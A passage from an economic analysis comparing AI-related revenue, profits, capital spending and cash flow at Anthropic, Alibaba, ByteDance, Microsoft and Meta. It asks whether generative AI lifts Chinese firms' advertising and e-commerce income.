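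Anthropic is harder to dismiss. It told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Adjusted profit leaves out certain costs, often including shares given to staff, so Anthropic may have made a loss under standard accounting rules. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, which averages some $108 billion a year, more than its current revenue. If growth slows as much as Anthropic warns it might, the profit could quickly disappear.

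Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted profit of CNY 8.8 billion ($1.3 billion) in the September quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its AI labs and apps lost CNY 10.5 billion ($1.6 billion). That loss was three times as large as a year earlier, partly because the Qwen app had become more expensive to run. The AI unit lost about CNY 2.40 for every yuan of sales. Alibaba and OpenAI define losses differently, but Alibaba's unit appears to be losing more relative to sales.

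Chinese journalists disagree about what these results mean. 程, writing for the Beijing News, wrote that Alibaba's AI business was entering its harvest stage. 饶 agreed that the cloud was starting to pay off but wrote that Qwen was still burning money. 饶's article appeared on the news service of Tencent, which competes with Alibaba, but both journalists used Alibaba's own figures. 饶's description is more accurate because it covers the losses as well as the growth.

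Alibaba compares well with Microsoft in cloud revenue relative to capital expenditure. In the September quarter its cloud took in CNY 61 billion, or CNY 1.21 for each yuan of the whole group's CNY 50.5 billion capital expenditure. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to Bishop, and took in 73 cents of Azure revenue for each dollar. The difference could reflect a real Chinese cost advantage. But capital expenditure also pays for future sales, and the result depends on the quarter. In the previous quarter Alibaba spent CNY 67.8 billion, probably more than its cloud took in.

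Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was also negative in the quarter, at minus CNY 34.5 billion ($5.1 billion). Wu expects it to turn positive in the second half of 2028. The company expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years, but new export controls could make that harder.

### Returns through advertising and shopping

Defenders of the claim could reply that direct AI sales are the wrong measure, because generative AI may also increase what ByteDance and Alibaba earn from advertising and shopping. For example, it can answer shoppers' questions or help small sellers write product pages. A company needs a large audience to benefit this way, which fits Tian's argument about distribution.

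If generative AI had raised ByteDance's total revenue by 10%, the increase would be about $24 billion a year, six times the company's direct AI sales. Adding that to the generous count of Chinese AI revenue would bring the total to about $45 billion. That would still be about a third of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, but the gap would be much smaller.

Alibaba's results show little sign of such an effect. Its revenue from e-commerce in China fell 5% in the September quarter, 第一财经 reports, and so did the fees merchants pay it for advertising and other services. Excluding a new marketing program that reduced reported revenue, those fees would have grown 1%. Profit from e-commerce more than tripled, but smaller losses on fast delivery explain at least part of the increase. Alibaba faces strong competition at home, so AI may have prevented a larger fall in sales, but any such benefit was too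 small to produce much growth.

A better example is Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, which has added AI tools for buyers and small sellers. 程 reports that its daily users rose 23% and its paid orders 29% over the year. Orders grew faster than users, so users bought slightly more often on average, as would be expected if the tools made selling easier. But Xianyu may have grown for other reasons, such as shoppers trying to save money.

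American companies can gain from AI in the same ways. Meta also has an enormous audience, an advertising business and algorithms that choose what people see. Its revenue is about as large as ByteDance's and growing as fast. Google can use its models to improve the ads on its search pages and on YouTube. Anyone who credits ByteDance with AI income from advertising has to credit Meta and Google as well. If AI had a similar effect at all three companies, the American total would rise by far more than the Chinese one.

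ByteDance's fastest growth in advertising and shopping also came from outside China. TikTok's success with advertisers and shoppers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia is stronger evidence that a Chinese company can make money abroad than that conditions in China, such as the size of the domestic audience, give companies an edge.

Microsoft's results suggest that Tian is right about the importance of distribution. Microsoft has had access to leading AI models for years, but its revenue from search and advertising, after payments to partner sites, grew by only 12% in the September quarter. Good models evidently aren't enough to make an advertising business grow as fast as ByteDance's. Meta's growth, however, shows that a company doesn't have to be Chinese to have the necessary audience.

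If China led in advertising, AI would add more to each dollar of sales at ByteDance than at Meta. Either company could measure its own gain by switching off the AI tools for a random group of advertisers and comparing their spending with that of other advertisers. Until such results are public, the best evidence available is the nearly identical growth of the two companies, which does not show that either leads.
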